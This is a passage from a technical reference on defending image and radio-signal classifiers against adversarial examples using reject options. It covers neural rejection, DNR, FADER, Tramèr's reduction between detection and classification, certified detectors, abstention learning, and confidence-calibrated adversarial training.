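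Even so, a single SVM with a positive bias can make the whole system accept inputs far from the training data. If 1.5% of SVMs have a positive bias and the cases are independent, about 14% of ten-class systems contain at least one. Mendes Júnior and colleagues push the bias down by adding a multiple of it to the quantity that training minimises. With ordinary SVMs, an operator can instead check that the threshold exceeds the largest bias. This check is also useful when the operator sets the threshold to reject a certain share of clean inputs, because scores on clean inputs are a poor guide to scores far from the data.

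### The test on the iCub robot

Melis and colleagues tested NR on images the robot had taken of household objects. The larger dataset, iCubWorld28, has 28 classes, with four different objects from each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates. Since the robot has trouble telling one cup from another, they also used iCubWorld7, which has one object of each kind. The attack tests used the first 100 images per class, or 2,800 images from the larger dataset and 700 from the smaller.

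The experiments compared three classifiers on the same features: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM that always answers, and an RBF SVM with the rejection rule. The attacker could change an image's pixels up to a fixed ℓ2 distance, and tried to lower the true class's score while raising another class's. In some tests the attacker could aim for any wrong class, and in others it had to reach a particular one.

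As the attacker's budget grew, the two classifiers without a reject option lost accuracy at about the same rate, so the RBF kernel gave little protection by itself. With the rejection rule, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests. The attack still succeeded eventually, but it needed a much larger change to the input to fool the robot as often.

On the seven-object dataset, Melis and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, raising it until each SVM missed a further 5% of its own class's images in a validation set. This made the system significantly harder to attack, but the robot refused more unaltered objects.

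The attacker needed to control only part of the image. In one example, Melis and colleagues changed only the pixels on the label of a detergent bottle. An attacker could in principle print such a pattern as a sticker, although the researchers did not make one.

### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

Melis and colleagues sort adversarial examples by where their features end up. A blind-spot example crosses a class boundary into a region with little or no training data. In the one-feature example, altering a cup until its feature value is 8 would produce a blind-spot example. The linear SVM gives the altered cup a high detergent score, but NR rejects it.

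An indistinguishable example has features that lie among those of another class's training examples. If the attacker moves the cup's feature value to 6, the cup gets a detergent score of 1, the same as the real bottle. No classifier that receives only this feature can tell the two apart. The defender would need different features, which for iCub means retraining the deep network.

A barely visible change to the image can move the features this far because the network amplifies it. Melis and colleagues altered each training image by an ℓ2 distance of 10, once in a random direction and once in an adversarial one. The random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average and the adversarial changes by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

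These figures do not show which kind of adversarial example results, since that also depends on how far apart the classes lie in feature space. According to Melis and colleagues, small changes to an image probably move it into a blind spot first, and larger changes then move it into another class. NR can therefore make attacks harder, but the underlying weakness remains as long as the network turns small pixel changes into large feature changes.

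### Deep neural rejection: checking several layers

An attacked image may look like an ordinary member of the wrong class by the penultimate layer, but its features in earlier layers may still be unusual. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore proposed deep neural rejection (DNR), which attaches RBF SVMs to several layers of the network.

With ten classes and three layers, the SVMs produce 30 scores. Another RBF SVM, the combiner, takes these scores as input and computes a final score for each class. If the highest final score is not above the threshold θ, the system rejects the input. Suppose an earlier layer's scores are highest for "cup" and the last layer's for "detergent". Few training images produce that pattern, so the input lies far from the combiner's stored examples and its final scores drop towards their biases.

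SVMs tend to do better on their own training examples than on new ones, so the combiner needs to learn from scores on examples the SVMs were not trained on. Sotgiu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, describes a way to get these scores, called stacked generalisation. It divides the training images into three parts, trains the layer SVMs on two of them and records their scores on the third. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then trains the combiner on all the recorded scores.

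Sotgiu tested DNR on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks were trained on 40,000 and 30,000 images respectively, and the SVMs on 10,000 others. Each of five runs used 1,000 test images. Sotgiu set θ to reject 10% of clean images, as in the original paper. *Deep Neural Rejection*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library SecML, sets θ with a single function that takes the desired rejection rate. It calculates θ on its test images, which a proper evaluation should avoid.

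The thesis also covers ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Sotgiu attacked each system with two search methods that both took the rejector into account. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies, counting rejections of attacked images as successes. The budgets are ℓ2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| System | MNIST, ε = 1.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | ImageNet10, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
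| Undefended network | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| Undefended network, refusing 10% at random (calculated) | 28% | 44% | 31% |
| NR | 60% | 43% | 41% |
| DNR | 71% | 53% | 55% |

The second row, random refusal, serves only as a baseline, since an attacker could try again after a refusal. It is useful because refusing at random adds six to eight points under this scoring rule. NR and DNR both did far better than this baseline on MNIST and ImageNet10. On CIFAR-10, DNR beat it by about nine points, but NR did no better.

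DNR was more accurate than NR because it was more often right about the images it accepted. For CIFAR-10 budgets between 0.1 and 1, NR rejected more images than DNR but still had lower accuracy. Both defences rejected more images as the attacker began to make small changes, so the early rise in their accuracy was partly real and not just an effect of the scoring rule. With larger changes, both lost the ability to detect the attacked images.

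The results depended heavily on the attack's search method. A standard attack left DNR with 100% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attack that tries a range of step sizes at each stage cut these figures to 71% and 53%.

### FADER: fewer stored examples

NR and DNR are slow because they compare each input with thousands of stored examples. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the SVMs with small RBF networks. An RBF network's score has the same form as an SVM's, a weighted sum of exponentials plus a bias, so it also approaches the bias far from the data. An SVM centres its exponentials on training examples, and the training procedure determines how many it keeps. With an RBF network, the designer fixes the number of centres in advance, and training adjusts their positions, widths and weights together. For a two-dimensional problem with three classes, an SVM used 34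 centres and an RBF network needed only three.

Sotgiu's thesis measures the savings. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, again with the lower accuracy from the two attacks:

| Rejector | Centres | Memory for centres | Time for 5,000 images | Accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 s | 38% |
| NR | 5,257 | 22 MB | 2.6 s | 43% |
| NR with FADER | 100 | 0.4 MB | 1.3 s | 40% |
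| DNR | 25,555 | 311 MB | 16.9 s | 53% |
| DNR with FADER | 1,000 | 22 MB | 4.9 s | 40% |

FADER removes almost all of the time that NR adds to running the network. It also makes DNR more than three times as fast, though DNR still takes four times as long as the network alone.

Crecchi and colleagues reported that the smaller rejectors performed about as well under attack as the originals. This was true of NR, which lost one to three points on the three datasets, and of DNR on ImageNet10, where both versions reached 55%. It was not true of DNR on MNIST, where FADER reduced accuracy from 71% to 62%, or on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, below the 44% for random refusal.

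### Neural rejection for radio signals

Researchers have since applied NR to speech and to radio. A receiver that monitors radio traffic may need to identify a signal's modulation, the scheme by which the signal carries data, before decoding the message. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, consider a military transmitter that adds a small disturbance to its signals so that an eavesdropper's network picks the wrong scheme. Rejecting such a signal saves the eavesdropper the effort of decoding it with the wrong method.

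Zhang and colleagues also measured how the disturbance grows inside the network. Attacked signals diverged further from the originals with each layer, and by the last layer they differed far more than signals with the same amount of random noise. This agrees with the iCub measurements. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for attacks at the last layer, where the anomaly is largest. DNR also uses earlier layers, partly because the same amplification can carry an input all the way into another class.

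The system combined NR with a network trained on signals with added random noise and on softened labels, which set the target for the right class at about 0.91 instead of 1. The threshold rejected 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly.

The benefit varied widely between modulation schemes. When the disturbance had a tenth of the power of the background noise, accuracy rose from 16% to 98% for AM-SSB and from 2% to 31% for QPSK, but fell from 86% to 83% for PAM4. When the disturbance was as strong as the noise, accuracy for QPSK was 2%. That figure counts rejections as correct, so the system rejected at most 2% of the attacked QPSK signals. This is well below the overall rejection rate for clean signals, which suggests that the attack had moved many of the QPSK signals deep into another class. The attack took only one gradient step for each target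 class, so a stronger search might have done more damage.

In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) instead trained the network on attacked signals, which moved the classes further apart in feature space. NR can then reject a wider region between them. In the one-feature example, the cup and the detergent bottle lie 3 apart, and the system rejects a stretch of about 0.7 between them. If they lay 6 apart, the stretch would be about 3.6, and the attacker would have to cross all of it. The new system outperformed the earlier one at the same 10% rejection rate.

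Both of those attacks need a separate disturbance for each signal. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, tested a single disturbance that the attacker can add to any signal. They calculated it from 50 signals, tried it on 5,490 others, and repeated the process ten times. When the disturbance was as strong as the noise, the system with NR was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network.

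### What later attacks did to DNR

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack went wrong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined published defences to find out which it was. Four of the paper's seven authors, including Sotgiu, had also worked on DNR.

On a sample of 100 images, DNR kept 75% accuracy under the original type of attack. Accuracy fell to 3% when Pintor and colleagues gave the attack more steps and changed its objective so that it would avoid the rejection region. A standard automated attack, which adjusts its own step size, reduced accuracy to 2% without these changes.

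The first attack failed partly because the scores have almost no slope far from the stored examples. These attacks follow the slope to find useful pixel changes, but neural rejection works because every score in that region is close to its bias, which also makes the scores nearly flat. In the one-feature example, the detergent score changes by only about 0.02 between 8 and 10. An attack that enters such a region can get stuck, and the system rejects its result even if the attacker could have reached an accepted error within the same budget. Pintor and colleagues found that the original attack had stopped too early on every image and had sometimes become trapped in the rejection region.

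The test conditions differed from those in Sotgiu's thesis, so the 3% does not directly replace the later figures of 71% and 53%. It does mean that those figures are best read as upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Sotgiu concludes that the defences in the thesis help against an attacker who knows the system only when the changes to the input are small. They were more effective against attackers who did not know about the rejector, and Sotgiu considers this lack of knowledge the usual situation in practice.

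## Attacks that take the rejector into account, and the limits theory sets

A rejector looks most effective when the attacker doesn't know it exists. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner found ways to evade all ten of the proposed adversarial-example detectors they studied.

The one-feature example from the previous section shows how a test can make the defence look stronger than it is. The cup has a feature value of 3 and the detergent bottle 6, and neural rejection accepts the label "detergent" from about 4.85 to 7.2. Suppose an attacker wants the system to label the cup as detergent but only knows about the linear classifier, whose boundary lies at 4.5. If the attacker stops as soon as the linear label changes, the cup ends up just past 4.5. If the attacker raises the linear detergent score as far as a budget of 5 allows,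 the cup ends up at 8. Neural rejection rejects both, so the tester counts two successes for the defence, even though increasing the cup's feature value by about 1.85 would have made the system accept it as detergent.

### The defence-aware objective

Sotgiu and colleagues therefore attacked DNR, which judges an image by its features at several layers, with full knowledge of its scores and threshold. They treat rejection as an extra class, numbered 0, whose score is always θ. For an image x of class y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

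s_y(x′) − max s_k(x′), taken over all classes k except y and 0,

while keeping the distance between x and x′ at most ε. This lowers the true class's score and raises that of its strongest competitor.

The attack leaves out the reject class because a rejected image is a failure for the attacker. Suppose θ is 0 and an altered cup scores −0.3 for "cup" and −0.2 for "detergent". If rejection were a competing class, this would count as a success, since 0 is higher than −0.3. With rejection left out, the attacker keeps trying to raise the detergent score. The objective is already negative, at −0.1, but the system still rejects the image. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget to push the objective as low as possible, instead of stopping when the label first changes.

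The attacker finds x′ in steps, each of which changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted image.

Lowering the cup score by 0.1 improves this objective exactly as much as raising the detergent score by 0.1, but only raising the detergent score brings the image closer to acceptance. The search can therefore drift into a region where every score is low. Pintor and colleagues later changed the objective to avoid this problem.

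### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots accuracy against the attacker's budget, and its shape can reveal a bad attack. The curve should never rise, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change. The only exception is the jump just above ε = 0, which comes from counting rejections differently on clean and attacked inputs. The attack on the linear score makes the curve rise elsewhere. With a budget of 2, the attack moves the cup to 5, where the system accepts the wrong label, but with a budget of 5 it overshoots to 8 and fails.

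The curve should also reach zero at very large budgets, because an attacker who can change the whole image can replace it with an ordinary picture of another class that the system accepts. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack failed to find changes that would work.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives the example of an MNIST detector by Raghuram and colleagues. They reported in 2021 that it missed at most 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 20%. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, much more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. Replacing a digit with one from another class would have defeated the detector, so the attack they tested can't have been close to the strongest one.

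### Robust risk with rejection

To compare systems with and without a reject option, Tramèr uses a measure that counts failures on clean and attacked inputs together. Write f(x) for the system's output and ⊥ for a rejection. The robust risk with rejection at distance ε is

R(ε) = E [ max 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ],

where the maximum runs over every x̂ within ε of x. The symbol E means the average over clean inputs x with labels y, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The system therefore fails on an image if it misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if any permitted change produces an accepted wrong answer.

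At θ = 0.8, the invented classifier from the start of this reference misclassified or rejected 120 of 1,000 clean inputs and accepted 100 attacked inputs with wrong answers. If the attacked inputs are altered versions of the same 1,000, and no stronger attack exists, its robust risk is between 12% and 22%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Its robust accuracy is therefore 78% to 88%, below the 90% it scored when every rejection of an attacked input counted as a success. A system that rejects everything would score 100% on that earlier measure, but its robust risk is also 100%, because rejecting a clean input counts as an error.

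Many papers report only how often a detector rejects clean inputs and how often it misses attacks. Tramèr gets an upper bound on the robust risk by adding these two rates to the classifier's ordinary error rate. For the invented classifier, that gives 11% + 25% + 5% = 41%. The bound is pessimistic because it can count one image several times, and because it treats an attacked input as a failure even when the system accepts it and labels it correctly.

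### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting an altered image is only a factor of two easier, in terms of distance, than recognising what it showed before the attack. Given a detector (a classifier with a reject option) that has robust risk β at distance ε, one can build an ordinary classifier with robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

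The new classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's class.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x of class y, it classifies x as y, and it either classifies every other image within ε of x as y or rejects it. An attacker who moves x by at most ε/2 produces an image x̂ that is still within ε of x, so if the detector accepts x̂, it must classify it as y.

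If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Since x′ lies within ε of x and the detector accepts it, its class must also be y. The new classifier is therefore correct whenever the attacker moves x by at most ε/2. Its clean accuracy is no lower than the detector's, because the two differ only on images the detector rejects, and a rejected clean image already counted as an error.

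The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid words are 000 and 111. Noise that flips one or two bits can't turn one valid word into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. If noise flips only one bit, the nearest valid word is the original, so the receiver can correct one error. Clean images correspond to valid words, and the search in step 2 corresponds to the correction.

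The search makes the classifier slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With ε/2 = 4/255, most can take nine values, so an exhaustive search would have to check up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. More efficient searches exist, but no known method reliably solves this problem for a deep network.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose robust risk with rejection at distance ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and rejects x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it would get a different class.

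Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by ε to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong class. Then the classifier gives that wrong class to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x. The proof relies on this halfway point, which exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances but not for every metric. Tramèr nevertheless states the theorem for all metrics.

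This construction lowers clean accuracy. The detector classifies a clean image correctly only if the classifier is right on everything within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and robust on 60%, the detector classifies only 60% of clean images correctly. It rejects most or all of the others, so its false-positive rate could be up to 40%.

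In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) also found a trade-off between performance on clean inputs and robustness. They studied two-class classifiers that can abstain, and the trade-off held regardless of how the designer chose the region for abstaining.

Tramèr's first theorem also carries known trade-offs over from classifiers to detectors. For some tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a certain robust risk at distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that risk at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

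### Fourteen published detectors

The reduction gives a quick check on a new detector. If someone reports 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, the reduction implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier at the time reached only about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table shows six of the comparisons:

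| Dataset and distance | Detector's ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

None of the detectors' inventors had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the defences. The check doesn't prove a result wrong, and a gap of two points, as in the last row, is weak evidence. But a gap of 40 points is hard to explain unless the detector was tested with a weak attack. The benchmark classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, so a new detector needs to be compared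 with current ones.

The DNR figures in Sotgiu's thesis pass the check easily. On CIFAR-10, DNR had 53% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, which implies a classifier with at most 53% accuracy at 0.1. Tramèr's benchmark, a network trained on attacked images, had 66% accuracy without a reject option at 0.85, more than four times the distance used for DNR. On MNIST, DNR had 71% accuracy at 1.5, and the benchmark had 72% at 2.1. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differed, but it suggests that DNR added less robustness than training on attacked images does.

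### Detectors with a proof of robustness

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, so the evidence for its robustness doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks tried. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter built a certified detector in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* by adding an "abstain" class to the network and training classification and detection jointly.

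In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) explain that the proof must show that, at every point within the budget and for each wrong class, either the true class or the abstain class scores higher. The verifier can't check every point, so it uses interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

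The ranges are often too wide. Suppose two pixels, a and b, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The method puts a − b between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer adds b back, the result equals a, but the method gives a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The verifier can therefore fail to prove that a network is robust on an image even when it is.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported a provable robust error of 63.63%. Tramèr compared their detector with the best certified classifier, by Zhang and others, at half the distance:

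| ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

By the converse theorem, the classifier's 39% at 4/255 implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The real detector came within 3% of that and runs fast, but its error on clean images was high, at 55.6% for the smaller budget and 66.37% for the larger one. For the larger budget, the provable error is only about 1.5 points above the clean error, so nearly every image that the system gets right is also safe from attack.

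Baharlouei and colleagues improved the method by using several abstain classes. An extra layer could merge these classes into one, but it would make the ranges wider and the proofs weaker. Training alone sent all the adversarial examples to a few of the abstain classes, so they added a term that spreads the examples across the abstain classes. Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 5% compared with a single abstain class.

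If the 37% in the table rose by that much, the detector would exceed 39%. This wouldn't contradict Tramèr, because 39% was only the best result for certified classifiers at the time. With unlimited computing time, one could certify more images for any robust network by checking every permitted change.

### What the reduction leaves open

Tramèr's theorems don't account for computing time, and a real system has to answer quickly. A fast detector could exist for a problem where every robust classifier is slow. Researchers have constructed artificial problems for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and the reduction can't be used to show that detection is also hard for these problems.

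Tramèr doubts that this explains the results of published detectors. Nobody has found a way to make classifiers much more robust with extra computing time, and growing evidence points to a shortage of data instead. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The reduction uses the finished detector as it is, so it needs no additional data. This is a good reason to suspect the detectors' results, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

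The theorems also require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, such as printed stickers, don't meet this requirement if the distance between two images is the area of the smallest single patch that covers every pixel where they differ. Adding a small patch in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right makes two small changes, but a single patch covering both would be nearly as large as the image. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar reduction holds for such attacks.

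### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that abstention can protect a classifier even if the attacker replaces test inputs with anything at all. They assume that

- a single fixed function gives every input its right label, at training and at test time;
- this function belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is;
- the system sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject.

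The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on n clean labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about h then alters as many of the n test inputs as they like. Rejectron searches the function class for another function that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, and rejects every test input where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such function remains.

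The true function is always a candidate, since it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many accepted test inputs, the true function would disagree with h there, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Clean test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so few can fall in a simply shaped region that contains no training examples.

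With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch with accepted wrong answers is at most

b = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension. The share of the batch that consists of unaltered but rejected inputs is also at most b. For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, b is 7.6%. With a million of each, it falls to 0.9%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, apart from logarithmic factors.

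The false-positive rate among clean inputs can exceed b, because b is a share of the whole batch. If the attacker alters 90% of the inputs, the rate among the remaining clean ones may be up to 10b. There is no useful limit on how many altered inputs the system rejects, and there shouldn't be one, since the attacker may submit only nonsense.

Seeing the whole batch matters because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it thousands of times. A rejector that evaluates each input separately would accept every copy, but Rejectron can detect that many test inputs fall in a region without training examples.

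The guarantee is difficult to use with deep networks, whose VC dimension is very large. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method performed poorly in practical deep-learning tests against a recent attack aimed at systems that see the test batch.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must handle each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Abhishek Shetty introduced an online version of the problem in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a clean input or one the attacker has chosen freely, and isn't told which. It answers or abstains, then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean.

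A learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs can do very well. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that keeps every function consistent with the labels so far and measures how much uncertainty remains. It abstains if both labels would leave much of that uncertainty. Otherwise, it picks the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes much of it.

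Their measure starts below (1 + β)ᵈ, where the operator chooses β. It never drops below 1, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so the learner can make at most d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. Over T rounds, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average. With a million rounds, d = 1 and β = T, the limits are 48 mistakes and an average of two clean abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects.

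A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution can be forced to make many more errors. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs must total about √T over T rounds. They divide the rounds into about √T equal blocks, only one of which is clean, and the learner can't tell which. If it abstains, the chance that the input was clean is about 1/√T. But each block also contains a rare input with the opposite label from the rest, so answering also has about a 1/√T chance of error. Over T rounds, either choice leads to about √T errors.

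Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Over T rounds, mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff between the two when the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can limit mistakes to about T^α and clean abstentions to about d·T^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better. Ignoring constant factors, halving the limit on mistakes doubles the limit on clean abstentions. With d = 1 and a million rounds, for example, the limits could be 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions.

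These results assume that a function in the class labels every input correctly. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops that assumption and lets the attacker choose the labels too. The learner uses pairs of functions that bracket a function in the class, one never above it and the other never below it. It answers where the two agree and abstains where they differ, so a pair around the best function makes no mistake that the best function wouldn't make. For linear classifiers and some neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1, both clean abstentions and mistakes beyond those of the best function can grow roughly as T^(2/3), even if the attacker adapts to the learner's earlier answers.

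The learner needs feedback, though Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same guarantees if it sees labels only when it answers. Feedback is easy to get in some settings. Their example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take, starts work on it, and soon finds out whether the prediction was right. An image classifier, by contrast, often never receives the right label.

### Why these guarantees don't contradict Tramèr

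Tramèr's theorems concern small changes to clean images, and the right answer is always the original image's class. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a truck, accepting it as "truck" counts as an error under robust risk with rejection. For Goldwasser and colleagues, and in the online papers, "truck" is the right answer because the correct label depends on the input the system receives. They can therefore allow unlimited changes, while a security evaluation curve has to fall to zero.

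The reduction also needs a detector that stays fixed while the slow classifier searches around an altered image, and that never accepts a misclassified image near the original. Rejectron's guarantee covers only the inputs in the batch, so it may accept and misclassify a nearby image that nobody submitted. An online learner keeps changing as it sees labels, and its guarantee limits only the total number of mistakes, so an attacker may still fool it on a particular image.

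Palumbo and colleagues combined rejection with access to the test batch, using Tramèr's converse construction to reject an image if a small change would alter its class. In theory, this combination can tolerate changes three times as large as those tolerated by a system that has access to the batch but can't reject, although their algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, they report 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier without rejection.

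That comparison doesn't show how much access to the batch helped, because a detector that processes each image separately could do as well. Tramèr's benchmark classifier had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, which already implies a slow detector of this kind with 79% at 8/255. NR and DNR also process each image separately, with a threshold that stays fixed during the attack, so Tramèr's reduction applies to them but the guarantees for batches and online learners don't.

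## Training a rejector on attacked inputs

Most of the rejectors described so far learned from clean inputs alone, so their scores were least reliable on the inputs an attacker would choose. An obvious remedy is to include attacked inputs in the training data. Adversarial training already does this for classifiers without a reject option. It looks for network parameters w that solve

min over w of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ],

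where f is the network, δ is the change to the image and L is the usual training loss. The inner search finds the most damaging permitted change, and the outer one adjusts the network to answer correctly in spite of it. The inner search usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), the stepwise search from the previous section.

A designer who adds a reject option must also decide how the network should handle attacked images. The designer could train it to still classify them correctly or to give low confidence on them.

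### Teaching the network to be unsure

Standard adversarial training rewards high confidence everywhere within ε of a training image but does not constrain the classifier beyond that distance, so an attacker can often find confident errors just outside it. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), developed by Stutz and colleagues, instead trains the classifier to become less confident as the image moves away from the original.

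During training, the attacker maximises the network's confidence in any wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ).

The network then learns to match a softened label, which mixes the true label with an even spread over all K classes:

ỹ = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is then 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the change to the image uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.10, which is chance level, when it uses half. Half of each training batch is clean, so the network still has to learn the right labels. After training, the system rejects images with low confidence.

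This also helps on clean images. Suppose two ordinary images from different classes lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training trains the network to give both labels at both points, so it must misclassify one of them. When one image appears as an altered version of the other, CCAT trains the network only to be uncertain, so it can still label both correctly. On CIFAR-10, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of clean images before any rejection, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training with the same mix of clean and attacked images and 8.3% for ordinary training.

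The next table gives the error rate under attack after rejection, in per cent. The threshold is set to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. Like Δ-MDS, the Mahalanobis detector uses distances to class averages. CCAT and adversarial training used only ℓ∞ attacks during training.

| Method | SVHN, ℓ∞ 0.03 | SVHN, ℓ2 2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2 |
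|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial training | 56.0 | 99.4 | 62.7 | 98.4 |
| CCAT | 39.1 | 29.0 | 68.4 | 52.2 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 73.0 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 90.6 |

CCAT performed far better against the unfamiliar ℓ2 attacks, but it was not robust to every unfamiliar attack. When the ℓ∞ budget doubled to 0.06, its error on CIFAR-10 rose to 92.4%.

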